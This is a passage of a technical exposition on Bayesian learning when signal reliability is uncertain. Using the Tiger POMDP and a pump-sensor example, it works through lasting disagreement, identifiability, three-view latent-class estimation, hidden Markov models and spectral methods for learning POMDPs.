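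If 70% of the growls come from the left, f_A(0.7) = 1.764 and f_B(0.7) = 0.756, a ratio of 7/3. Ada's odds go from 1 to 7/3, so her probability ends at 0.70. Ben's go from 1/9 to 7/27, so his ends at about 0.21. For these densities, the ratio of the integrals is exactly (r + 2) ÷ (n − r + 2) at every stage, which makes it easy to calculate Ada's and Ben's probabilities along the way. The last two columns of the table show what they would believe if they knew that left growls have a frequency of 0.7 when the tiger is on the left and 0.3 when it is on the right.

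| Growls heard, 70% from the left | Ada, frequencies uncertain | Ben, frequencies uncertain | Ada, frequencies known | Ben, frequencies known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.967 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 0.692 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.699 | 0.205 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0.206 | 1 | 1 |

Each extra left growl is further evidence about the tiger's location if the growl frequencies are known. But if they are uncertain, a long-run share of 0.7 left growls fits a tiger on the left and a 70% accurate microphone just as well as a tiger on the right and a 30% accurate one. These explanations are observationally equivalent, so Ada and Ben can weigh them against each other only by how plausible they found each one to begin with.

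The gap between them has widened from 0.40 to 0.49, although they saw the same evidence and interpreted it with the same densities. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, shows that whenever people consider every frequency possible in each state, disagreement grows for some pairs of priors.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. After 1,000 growls, Ada and Ben both put the probability that the next one comes from the left at about 0.699, and their forecasts differ by less than 0.001, but they still disagree about where the tiger is. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the state is what matters in most economic decisions. Someone deciding whether to buy an asset, for example, cares about the dividend it will pay, not about how often news about the dividend is good.

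This also affects whether Ada should open a door. On this record, her probability for "tiger left" never exceeds 0.70, even if she keeps giving up reward to hear more growls for the rest of her life. She needs 0.9 to open the right-hand door with a single decision left, and at 0.70 opening it has an expected reward of −23.

### Small doubts and lasting disagreement

Ada and Ben's densities are very broad, and most people know their instruments better than that. One might hope that a small doubt about the signals would cause only a small disagreement in the end.

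Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as a person's beliefs about the signal frequencies narrow towards a single value for each state, with different values for different states, the person becomes ever more confident of eventually learning the true state. But to expect agreement, each person must also be confident that the other will learn it, and they may lack that confidence even when their doubts about the frequencies are tiny.

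In a modified version of the example, Ada's prior for "tiger left" is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/3. Ada is 99% sure that the microphone's accuracy lies between 70.5% and 71.5%, and she spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible accuracies. Ben does the same, but his range is 68.5% to 69.5%. Their views of the microphone seem nearly identical.

Suppose 71% of the growls come from the left. Ada expected that share if the tiger was on the left, and her density for it is then 9,901 times what it is if the tiger was on the right. Her probability for "tiger left" rises above 0.9999. Ben didn't expect that share in either case. It falls in the evenly spread part of his beliefs both times, so his density ratio is 1 and his probability stays at 1/3. If the share is 69%, Ben becomes almost certain and Ada stays at 2/3. If it is 50%, neither probability changes. Whatever the record, their final probabilities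 differ by at least about 1/3.

So before the first growl, Ada is 99% sure that she will find out where the tiger is and that Ben won't, while Ben is 99% sure that he will and that Ada won't.

Acemoglu and colleagues generalise this in their fragility theorem. For any model in which two people are certain of the signal frequencies, even the same frequencies, there is a way to add arbitrarily little uncertainty that makes both almost sure their final beliefs will differ by more than a fixed amount. If their priors for the state differ, their final beliefs differ by more than that amount at every long-run frequency.

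The theorem proves only that some small doubts have this effect. If Ada and Ben had the same narrow range for the microphone, each would expect the other to learn too. The example also relies on the range having sharp edges, since Ada treats a share just inside her range as overwhelming evidence and a share just outside it as no evidence.

For smoother beliefs, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the answer depends on the tails of the densities, meaning how quickly a person's density falls off far from the expected frequency. Suppose Ada expects the microphone to be 90% accurate and Ben expects 60%. The tiger is on the left, Ada is right about the microphone, and 90% of the growls come from the left. This surprises Ben, who expected 60% with the tiger on the left and 40% with the tiger on the right. The observed share is 30 percentage points from the first figure and 50 from the second, and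 the tails of his density determine how strongly the smaller gap favors the left.

If Ben's beliefs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio in favour of "tiger left" is e⁸, about 3,000. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the ratio is e³², about 80 trillion. The surer Ben was of his estimate, the more strongly the surprising record favours "tiger left", and he ends up agreeing with Ada. But if his density has a thick tail that falls only with the square of the distance from his estimate, the ratio is about (0.5 ÷ 0.3)², or 2.8, however narrow his beliefs become. Starting from even odds, Ben then gives "tiger left" a probability of about 0.74, while Ada is practically certain of it.

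Thin tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, therefore preserve agreement as the doubts shrink, but thick tails, such as those of the Pareto and t-distributions, don't. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that thick tails arise naturally from thin ones, because a normal distribution whose variance is uncertain becomes a t-distribution. So disagreement is more likely to last when people are unsure how far to trust their own estimates. But in this smoother class, the disagreement shrinks to nothing as the two expected frequencies approach each other. People who expect almost the same frequency can disagree widely and permanently only if their beliefs are as abrupt as Ada and Ben's narrow ranges.

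Expecting to disagree can change what people do before any signal arrives. In one of the paper's examples, an asset will pay 1 in state A and nothing in state B. Its owner gives A a probability of, say, 1/3, and a buyer who can name the price gives it 2/3. If both know the signal frequencies, they trade at once. The buyer pays 1/3 for something worth 2/3 to her, and she gains nothing by waiting because both will value the asset equally after the signals. If they have small doubts like Ada and Ben's, the buyer expects to learn the state while the owner's probability of A stays at 1/3. She therefore expects, with probability 2/3, to pay 1/3 for an asset she knows is worth 1. Waiting is worth 4/9 to her and trading now only 1/3, so she waits.

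All these results concern the limit of endless data. For shorter streams, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if people would agree when the frequencies are known, then people with small enough doubts about the frequencies also come close to agreeing, for as long a stretch as one likes, before any later divergence. Early signals carry only coarse information, such as whether most growls come from the left, and this information has the same implications under both people's models. The differences between the models start to matter only when there are enough signals to estimate the frequency precisely. In the paper's illustration, the priors are again 2/3 and 1/3, and people know the frequencies to about three decimal places. The expected disagreement first falls, then begins to climb quickly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches 5/9, which is more than the initial 1/3.

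Disagreement can last even when people start with the same prior, unlike Ada and Ben, who had different priors about the tiger. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026), everyone shares a prior, and news spreads from primary sources through a network, with an uncertain amount of noise in the messages. People at different distances from the sources end up with different beliefs, even as the number of sources grows large. Beliefs can also diverge for reasons other than uncertainty about what signals mean. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) proves that when the state has several dimensions, Bayesian agents can move apart on all of them at once.

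### Knowing which way a signal points

A natural objection is that Ada and Ben's difficulty comes from a doubt nobody has. They think the microphone may be worse than chance, in which case a left growl would be evidence for a tiger on the right. People may be unsure how reliable a signal is, but surely they know which state it favours.

Most of the difficulty goes away if both people are certain that each signal is right more than half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2006 that both people then expect to learn the state and to agree, as before. A 70% share of left growls has only one explanation in this case.

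However, the 2016 paper has an exception for people who also rule out accuracies that others consider possible. Suppose Ada is sure that the microphone is between 75% and 100% accurate wherever the tiger is. Ben agrees about a tiger on the left, but he is sure that the microphone is at least 99% accurate if the tiger is on the right. Both therefore treat a growl from the left as evidence that the tiger is on the left. They have unlimited data, in which 24.5% of the growls come from the left. Ada becomes certain that the tiger is on the right and that the microphone is 75.5% accurate. Ben considers that combination impossible. Among the possibilities he allows, a tiger on the left makes this record least unlikely, so he becomes certain that the tiger is on the left.

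Acemoglu and colleagues also dispute that people know for sure which hypothesis a signal supports. In one of their examples, a university president is deciding on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The head of the department tells her that one journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Two more would make her more inclined to approve the promotion, but 2,000 more would make her start to doubt what she had been told about the journal. In the other example, inspectors look for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if they find residue everywhere in the country, they will suspect that the instruments are faulty or are reacting to something in the local geography.

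These examples show that more signals of one kind need not always strengthen the same conclusion. They are less telling about ordinary records, because the president begins to doubt the journal only when the number of papers becomes absurd, whereas Ada and Ben disagree over an unremarkable 70%. But the fragility result doesn't depend entirely on such reversals. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a weaker version for beliefs in which a higher share of *a* signals never counts against A. In that version, the probability each person assigns to lasting disagreement stays above zero as the doubts shrink, but it need not approach one.

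They have another reason for not letting people rule frequencies out. Someone might be certain that the frequency of left growls is either 0.7 or 0.3, and then hear 60% of growls from the left year after year. In the long run, that is impossible under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule still makes this person certain that the tiger is on the left, because 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than to 0.3. However long the record, the person attributes the gap between 60% and 70% to chance and keeps forecasting 70%, whereas someone who rules out no frequency will come to forecast 60%.

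A simple case shows exactly how much a slight doubt about direction limits learning. Suppose an agent knows that its hearing is either 70% or 30% accurate, and gives the first a probability of 0.999. If 70% of the growls come from the left, then however many it hears, they can multiply the odds of "tiger left" by at most 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999. An agent with a prior of 0.5 ends at 0.999 and one with a prior of 0.1 at 0.991, which is nearly the same. But an agent that began at one in a million ends at only about one in a thousand, whereas 100 growls were enough to overcome the same prior when it knew its accuracy for certain.

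### What data can never update

The limiting odds reflect a general fact about Bayesian statistics, which is that having a posterior doesn't mean having learned something. A prior whose probabilities add up to one always yields a posterior that does so too, and some Bayesians have therefore taken the view that identifiability needn't worry them. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote a remark by Eberly and Carlin that "in some sense identifiability is a non-issue for Bayesian analyses". But Joseph Kadane observed in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood function, the probability of the data under each value of the parameters, and adding a prior doesn't change that function. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because in an unidentified model there are always quantities about which the data are uninformative,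 so their prior and posterior distributions are identical.

The exact statement separates what the data identify, λ, from the remaining parameters, θ. If the probability of the data D depends only on λ, then

p(λ, θ | D) = p(λ | D) × p(θ | λ)

The first factor on the right describes ordinary learning. The second is the prior distribution of θ given λ, which doesn't depend on the data D. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) traces this description to Poirier and others. It credits Moon and Schorfheide with a rigorous proof in 2012 that, in the limit, the posterior of λ concentrates on its true value and the posterior of θ becomes its prior given that value.

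For Ada and Ben, λ is the long-run share of left growls and θ is the tiger's position. Before the first growl, each of them could have written a table with a row for every possible share, giving the probability they would assign to "tiger left" if they learned that share was the true one. In the row for 0.7, Ada would have written 0.70 and Ben 0.21. By listening, they find out which row applies, but they never get a reason to change the probability in it.

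Their overall opinion about the tiger does change. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that the data can be informative about an unidentified parameter if the prior links it to an identified one. Ada's prior makes such a link because she thinks high shares of left growls are more plausible if the tiger is on the left. If she had thought each share equally plausible whether the tiger was on the left or the right, her table would have had 0.50 in every row, and she would have stayed at 0.50 forever. So a posterior that differs from the prior doesn't show that the data identify the parameter, because the change may come from a link in the agent's own prior.

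The link can also work by excluding values outright, as *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) notes. Take the pump whose sensor reads 1 on 60% of days, and suppose the agent knows that the sensor never reads 1 when the pump is stopped. If the pump runs on a fraction r of days and the sensor detects it with probability a, then r × a = 0.6. Since a cannot exceed 1, the pump must run on at least 60% of days. The agent will learn this from any prior that allows for the truth, but where it expects r to lie between 0.6 and 1 depends on the prior. Given unlimited readings, an agent that starts with every combination of r and a equally likely will expect the pump to run on 78% of days, while one that starts with more confidence in sensors, with a density of 10a⁹ for a, will expect 67%.

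Certainty about the microphone's accuracy also removes the ambiguity, since θ then follows from λ. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification artificial. They find that, in models with a fixed number of parameters, a prior can produce identification only if it puts all its weight on a single value. Their genuine cases are among models in which the identified quantity is infinitely detailed, such as an unknown function. If the prior treats the function as a random draw from a family with one unknown setting, the function, unlike a single long-run frequency, can contain enough detail to reveal that setting.

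An agent can treat the missing assumption as one more hypothesis, but the data cannot always show whether it holds. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* examines this strategy for a restriction that would make a model identifiable. When the restriction is false, its posterior probability goes to zero as data accumulate for some true parameter values. For others it settles above zero, and the agent never learns that the restriction is false. The assumption that hearing is better than chance behaves in the same way. The agent that gave it a probability of 0.999, and started with even odds on the tiger, still gives it exactly 0.999 after an endless run of growls with 70% from the left. To improve on that number, the agent would need something else, such as a second microphone or a prior that favours simple explanations.

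## Learning how sensors work from three independent views

An agent with two sensors can record how often they agree, which is evidence of how accurate they are. If their errors are independent, two poor sensors will contradict each other more often than two good ones. The same problem arises in medicine when several doctors assess a patient and nobody knows the right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave an early method for estimating how often each observer errs without knowing any patient's true condition.

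We can solve the simplest case by hand. Suppose the pump in the sealed room runs on half of all days. Let the state y be +1 when it runs and −1 when it is stopped, and code each sensor's reading x the same way. Each sensor is equally accurate in both states. Given the state, one sensor's errors carry no information about another's (conditional independence).

If a sensor is right with probability q, then x × y is +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, so its average is a = 2q − 1. A perfect sensor has a = 1 and a useless one has a = 0. The agent can't calculate a directly because it never sees y, but it can multiply two sensors' readings. Since y² is always 1, x₁x₂ equals (x₁y)(x₂y), and since the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

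average of x₁x₂ = a₁ × a₂

Suppose the first two sensors agree on 74% of days, so the average product of their readings is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 would explain this, because 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but so would accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75, because 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. The agreement rate gives only one equation for the two unknown accuracies.

A third sensor adds one unknown and two equations. If it agrees with the first sensor on 78% of days and with the second on 71%, then

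a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.56, a₂a₃ = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.56 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. So a₁ is 0.8, which makes a₂ 0.6 and a₃ 0.7. The agent has thus learned the three accuracies, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, without seeing the pump.

The square root could also be negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15 give the same three products, which is the familiar relabelling of the two states. But the agent needs to know less to choose between the two solutions than it did with one microphone, because it only has to assume that most of its sensors are better than chance. If only the third sensor were wired backwards, the products 0.56 and 0.42 would turn negative while 0.48 stayed positive, so the agent could tell that the third sensor was wired the opposite way from the other two.

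*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses these equations to combine unreliable labelling rules. For example, an analyst looking for a politician's interviews in television news might use a face detector and a caption search. When there are many rules, each can belong to several groups of three, and the paper takes the mean or median of the resulting estimates.

In the Tiger problem, the agent needs only two views because it listens with the same ears both times. With a₁ = a₂, the 74.5% agreement gives a² = 0.49, so the accuracy is 0.85 or 0.15, as before. The agent has to know beforehand that the two accuracies are equal. If the first growl slightly impaired its hearing, an accuracy of 0.9 on the first listen and about 0.81 on the second would produce the same 74.5% agreement.

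### Unequal errors and rare states

Many sensors, including the noisy pump sensor, err more often in one state than in the other. Two readings a day could not distinguish between two models of the pump sensor. In the first model, the sensor has a 90% chance of reading 1 in one state and a 30% chance in the other. In the second, those chances are 75% and zero. A third daily reading separates the models, because the first predicts three ones on 37.8% of days and the second on 33.75%.

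The third reading also lets the agent calculate the whole model. Let u and v be the chances of a 1 in the two states. Both are solutions of z² = (u + v)z − uv. Averaged over days, z becomes the chance of a 1 and z² the chance of two ones. If the equation is first multiplied by z, the chance of three ones comes in as well:

0.45 = 0.6(u + v) − uv

0.378 = 0.45(u + v) − 0.6uv

The solution is u + v = 1.2 and uv = 0.27, so the two chances are 0.9 and 0.3. Since the overall share of ones is 0.6, each state occurs on half of the days. Ada and Ben couldn't have done this even with three microphones, because their tiger never moved, so all their readings came from one state.

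When the sensors also differ from each other, there are more unknowns. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) counts them for a yes-or-no condition: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each observer, plus the condition's prevalence, meaning the share of people who have it. The number of independent frequencies in the data is one less than the number of possible combinations of answers, because the frequencies add up to 1.

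| Observers | Unknown quantities | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

The method needs at least three observers. Walter and Irwig apply it to three radiologists who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three said no for 1,513 men and yes for 34, and they disagreed about the remaining 145. Walter and Irwig estimate that 5.4% of the men had the thickening, that the radiologists' false-positive rates were 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%, and that they missed 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases.

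If Walter and Irwig had treated the majority opinion as the truth, the estimated miss rates would have been only 14%, 25% and 16%, because a man with the condition counts as healthy if two radiologists miss it. However, their own estimates of the miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. By their estimate, only about 90 of the men had the condition, so there was little evidence about how often the radiologists missed it.

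Dawid and Skene's method handles conditions with more than two categories. In their example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method uses expectation-maximisation, which here alternates between guessing the patients' categories and estimating the observers' error rates. It can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

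Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid the repeated guessing. For a yes-or-no state, they measure how strongly the sensors' readings vary together in pairs. This gives each sensor's accuracy, averaged over the two states, up to a shared factor that depends on how common each state is. They then find that factor from how the readings vary together in threes. Their estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, provided that more than half of the sensors are better than chance and that any three are independent given the state. *FUSE* (2026) extends the calculation from yes-or-no verdicts to numerical scores, and applies it to automatic verifiers of answers when nobody has labelled any answer right or wrong.

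### Kruskal's condition

For more than two states, the central result is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, turned it into a general tool for models with hidden states. Suppose there are r hidden states, and state i has probability πᵢ. Each sensor has a table, M, with one row per state, and the row lists the probabilities of that sensor's readings in that state. If the three sensors are independent given the state, the probability of any triple of readings is

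P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σᵢ πᵢ × M₁(i, x₁) × M₂(i, x₂) × M₃(i, x₃)

Models of this form are called latent-class models. Kruskal's theorem says that the probabilities of the triples determine every πᵢ and all three tables, up to the naming of the states, if every πᵢ is above zero and

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

Here I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the Kruskal ranks of the three tables. The Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that *every* choice of I rows is linearly independent, whereas ordinary rank only requires that *some* choice of that size is independent. For example, a microphone might have the rows (0.85, 0.15) for "tiger left", (0.15, 0.85) for "tiger right" and (0.5, 0.5) for "not yet placed". Any two rows are independent, but the third is the average of the others, so the Kruskal rank is 2. If the third row were a copy of the first, the ordinary rank would still be 2, but the Kruskal rank would fall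 to 1. Any sensor that responds identically to two states therefore has a Kruskal rank of 1.

With two states, the ranks have to add up to 6 and none can exceed 2, so all three sensors must respond to the state. If one doesn't, the agent has only two views. With three states, the ranks have to add up to at least 8, which three yes-or-no sensors can't reach.

Two views are not enough to learn how the sensors work. The table of paired readings is a product of matrices, and other matrices have the same product, just as 0.48 is both 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.96 × 0.5. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) uses a third view to find the right matrices. The agent makes one table of how often each pair of readings occurs, and a second that counts only the occasions when the third reading was a 1. Each state contributes the same pattern to both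 tables, but in the second its contribution is multiplied by the chance of a 1 in that state. Multiplying the second table by the inverse of the first gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are those chances.

For the pump with three readings a day, the first table has the rows (0.45, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.25), and the second has (0.378, 0.072) and (0.072, 0.078). The multiplication gives a matrix with the rows (0.93, −0.27) and (0.07, 0.27). This matrix scales two directions without turning them, (0.9, 0.1) by 0.9 and (0.3, 0.7) by 0.3. These directions are the two rows of the sensor's table. The calculation has a stricter condition than Kruskal's theorem, which is that no state's row may be a mixture of the other states' rows. Under this condition, Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the amount of data the calculation needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

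Allman and colleagues extend Kruskal's theorem to more than three sensors by combining them into three groups and treating each group as a single sensor. With four states and five yes-or-no sensors, for example, two groups can be pairs, each with four possible joint readings, and the last sensor forms the third group. The ranks can then be 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no sensors are enough for r states, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 21 sensors are enough for a thousand states.

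This guarantee is generic, meaning that it can fail only for a set of probability values with zero total volume among all possible values. Having more independent frequencies than unknowns is not enough to ensure it. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman with three states and four yes-or-no sensors. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many values of the unknowns fit the same frequencies. Their formula requires five sensors in this case.

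Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is usually sufficient for data analysis because exceptions are unlikely. This is less reassuring for an agent with unknown sensors. The unresponsive pump sensor is an exception, and faults such as loose wires make unresponsive sensors more common than they would be if sensor probabilities were drawn at random. The results also assume that the agent knows the number of states, which Allman and colleagues call crucial to their approach.

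### Past, present and future

An agent with one sensor can still have three views if the hidden state persists for a while. In a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions or rewards, the past contains no further information about the future once the present state is given. Earlier, present and later observations are therefore three views of the present state that are independent given that state.

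Suppose the pump stays in the same condition from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and the noisy sensor gives one reading a day. If the pump is running today, yesterday's reading was a 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If it is stopped today, the probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Yesterday's reading works like a second, weaker sensor for today's condition, and tomorrow's reading like a third. From the frequencies of three-day records, the agent can recover 0.78 and 0.42 for the outer days, and 0.9 and 0.3 for the middle day, which are the observation model. It can then learn the transition probabilities by solving 0.78 = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s), where s is the probability that the pump stays in the same condition, which gives s = 0.8.

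With more states, a single earlier reading may not distinguish them all, so the agent has to use longer stretches. Allman and colleagues take k observations before the present one and k after it. They require that the tables for the past and the future both have rank r, so that no state's row is a weighted sum of the others, and that the present observation's table has Kruskal rank of at least 2. The total is then r + r + 2, exactly what Kruskal's condition demands. They prove that a stationary hidden Markov model, one whose state frequencies don't drift over time, generically meets these requirements if

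C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r

where κ is the number of possible observations and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. For five states, stretches of nine observations are enough if each observation has two possible values, and stretches of five if it has three. Ted Petrie had proved generic identifiability for these models some forty years earlier by a more direct route.

*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) replaces "generically" with explicit conditions. The transition table must have full rank, the chain must be ergodic (it keeps returning to every state and does not cycle), and every state must have a different distribution of observations. Among models that meet these conditions, the observations determine the number of states and all the probabilities, up to the naming of the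 states.

They also show that learning can fail without these conditions. If two states have the same transition probabilities, the transition table loses rank, and different mixtures of the two states' observation probabilities can produce the same data. The pump with independent days is the simplest case. Its chance of running tomorrow is the same whether or not it runs today, so yesterday's and tomorrow's readings carry no information about today's state. If states share an observation distribution, as with "running on mains power" and "running on the battery", a smaller model may fit the readings just as well, and the agent cannot recover the transitions between those states.

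In both cases, a smaller model that does meet the conditions produces exactly the same observations. An agent that finds two states has therefore found the number of states on the assumption that the conditions hold, and its data cannot confirm that assumption. (Researchers have extended tensor methods, which use tables of triples like those above, to agents that choose actions.)

### Two sensors with a shared fault

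All of these results depend on conditional independence. Suppose three pump sensors are each right 80% of the time, so a = 0.6 for each, but the first two share a power supply and tend to fail together. Each of them agrees with the third on 68% of days, as independence predicts, but they agree with each other on 90.5% of days instead of 68%. The average products are 0.81 for the first pair and 0.36 for the other two. An agent that assumes independence calculates

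a₁² = 0.81 × 0.36 ÷ 0.36 = 0.81 and a₃² = 0.36 × 0.36 ÷ 0.81 = 0.16

It concludes that the first two sensors are 95% accurate and that the third, the only one without the fault, is only 70% accurate. Walter and Irwig warn that this can happen with human observers, and they note that it might explain why their second radiologist appeared less accurate than the others.

The mistake matters most when the two faulty sensors agree and the third contradicts them. The agent then gives their reading a probability of about 99.4%, while the correct figure is about 55%. More data would not correct the mistake if the pump runs on half of the days and the errors don't depend on its condition, because each pattern of three readings then has the same probability under both models.

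If the agent knew the true answers, it wouldn't have this problem, because it could compare each sensor with the truth separately and would find 80% agreement each time. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) describes the error from a wrong independence assumption as arising only when the labels are missing.

A fourth sensor lets the agent test the assumption. Four independent sensors must satisfy (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) = (a₁a₃)(a₂a₄), and the agent can estimate all four products in brackets. If the new sensor is also 80% accurate and errs independently, the left side is 0.81 × 0.36 = 0.29 and the right side is 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13, so the agent learns that some errors are linked. It can't tell which ones, because the same data would arise if the first two sensors were independent and 95% accurate, while the third and fourth were 70% accurate and shared a fault. Walter and Irwig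 add that such tests may have little power to detect a problem, and that a bad fit can have other causes, such as observers who improve with practice.

The test can miss a fault that affects every sensor. Suppose the supply voltage is low on half of the days, and every sensor responds to the voltage and not to the pump. The readings are then independent given the voltage, so the agent will find two hidden states, accurate tables for all its sensors and an excellent fit, but the hidden states will describe the voltage instead of the pump. The theorems allow this because they identify whatever variable makes the readings independent, even if the agent wanted to know about a different one.

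The agent could instead include the fault in the hidden state. If each sensor responds to both the pump and the voltage, there are four states, one for each combination, and the readings are again independent given the state. But by Allman and colleagues' formula, the agent needs five yes-or-no sensors instead of three, and it has to know that there are four states. It must also work out which two of the four unnamed rows mean that the pump is running.

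### How much the agent assumed

Three yes-or-no sensors can produce eight patterns of readings. Without any assumption, an observation model for two states needs seven probabilities per state, or fourteen in all. If the sensors are independent given the state, it needs only three per state, or six in all. The independence assumption therefore fixes eight of the fourteen numbers before the first reading, and the agent learns the other six along with how common each state is.

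With five sensors, the unrestricted model has 62 parameters, and assuming independence reduces these to ten. The hidden state's prior probability brings the total to 11 unknowns. The data provide 31 independent frequencies, so the agent can check some of its assumptions, but not all.

An engineer might justify the independence assumption by noting that one sensor measures vibration and another heat, that they have separate power supplies, and that different companies made them. These are good reasons, but they are facts about how the readings depend on the pump and its surroundings. The agent needs some such knowledge to choose the right assumption, and it can't get all of it from the readings.

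## Learning hidden states by acting

An agent that can act has some choice over the evidence it gets. Suppose the agent watching the pump has two instruments and can read one of them each day. The pump may be running on mains power, running on its battery or stopped, and its condition changes from time to time. The two instruments respond differently:

| State of the pump | Chance of a 1 from the vibration sensor | Chance of a 1 from the mains meter |
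|---|---|---|
| Running on mains power | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Running on the battery | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Stopped | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The vibration sensor can't tell mains from battery, and the mains meter can't tell battery from stopped. But the chances of the two instruments' readings, taken as a pair, are different for each state, so an agent that uses both instruments may be able to tell all three states apart.

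Acting can also make hidden states harder to learn. An agent with a single sensor can treat its past, present and future readings as three independent views of the present state only if its actions don't depend on what it saw earlier. For example, if it restarts the pump today whenever yesterday's reading was a 0, tomorrow's reading depends on yesterday's even given the pump's condition today.

*Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar, 2016) avoids this by having the agent choose each action from its current observation alone. The agent then sorts its record by the action taken at the middle step. Within each batch, the three views are again independent given the hidden state, so the agent can apply the three-view calculation to one action at a time. The error in the learned observation model shrinks as one over the square root of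 the number of times the agent took the action. *A PAC RL Algorithm for Episodic POMDPs* (Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill, 2016) also builds on the three-view calculation. Its agent acts at random until it has enough data, estimates the model and then plans with it.

In their standard form, these methods require that no state's observation distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. This excludes aliased states and any world with more hidden states than observations, such as the pump, which has three conditions but only two possible readings. Shaw and colleagues set out to relax the requirement by combining the evidence from all the actions.

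### From counts to a model

Their agent picks actions uniformly at random and keeps one long record. It starts by counting. For each short history and each test of the kind a PSR uses, it finds every stretch of the record in which it took those actions, and calculates how often the observations matched. This gives an estimate of the Hankel matrix, a table of the probabilities of seeing a history's observations followed by a test's, if the agent takes the actions of both. For the Tiger problem, the part of the table with one listen before and one after is:

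| History | Test: growl on the left | Test: growl on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Growl on the left | 0.3725 | 0.1275 |
| Growl on the right | 0.1275 | 0.3725 |

An agent that knew the POMDP could write this table as a product of two others. The forward matrix gives the joint probability of each history and each present state, and here its rows are (0.425, 0.075) and (0.075, 0.425). The backward matrix gives the probability of each test from each state, and its rows are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). The rank of the Hankel matrix, which is the number of core tests in a linear PSR, can't exceed the number of hidden states. Under conditions described below, the rank equals the number of hidden states, so the agent can find that number by computing the rank.

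But factoring the table doesn't uniquely determine these two matrices, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. The agent therefore uses the factors a standard method gives (Shaw and colleagues use the singular value decomposition) and works in coordinates that differ from the true ones by an unknown matrix P.

It can already make forecasts in these coordinates. By counting sequences with one more step in the middle, the agent obtains an update matrix for each action a and observation o:

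M(a, o) = P × O(a, o) × T(a) × P⁻¹

T(a) is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. O(a, o) is a diagonal matrix containing the probability of o in each state. In this version, the observation depends on the state in which the agent acts, not the state it reaches. The update matrices, together with a starting vector and a final vector, form a linear PSR. To recover the POMDP from the PSR, the agent has to find P.

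It first adds up the update matrices for all the observations that can follow action a. The chances of those observations add up to 1 in every state, so the observation matrices drop out and leave M(a) = P × T(a) × P⁻¹. If T(a) has an inverse, the agent can then remove the transition as well:

M(a, o) × M(a)⁻¹ = P × O(a, o) × P⁻¹

A change of coordinates leaves eigenvalues unchanged, so the eigenvalues of this matrix are the chances of o in the different states. If these chances all differ, the eigenvectors are the columns of P, up to scaling. A full-rank action is one whose transition table has an inverse.

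Listening for the tiger is full-rank because it doesn't change the state. If the agent uses the table above as its first factor and the identity matrix as its second, its update matrix for a left growl has the rows (0.8725, 0.1275) and (−0.1275, 0.1275). One entry is negative, so the entries can't be probabilities, but the matrix's eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15.

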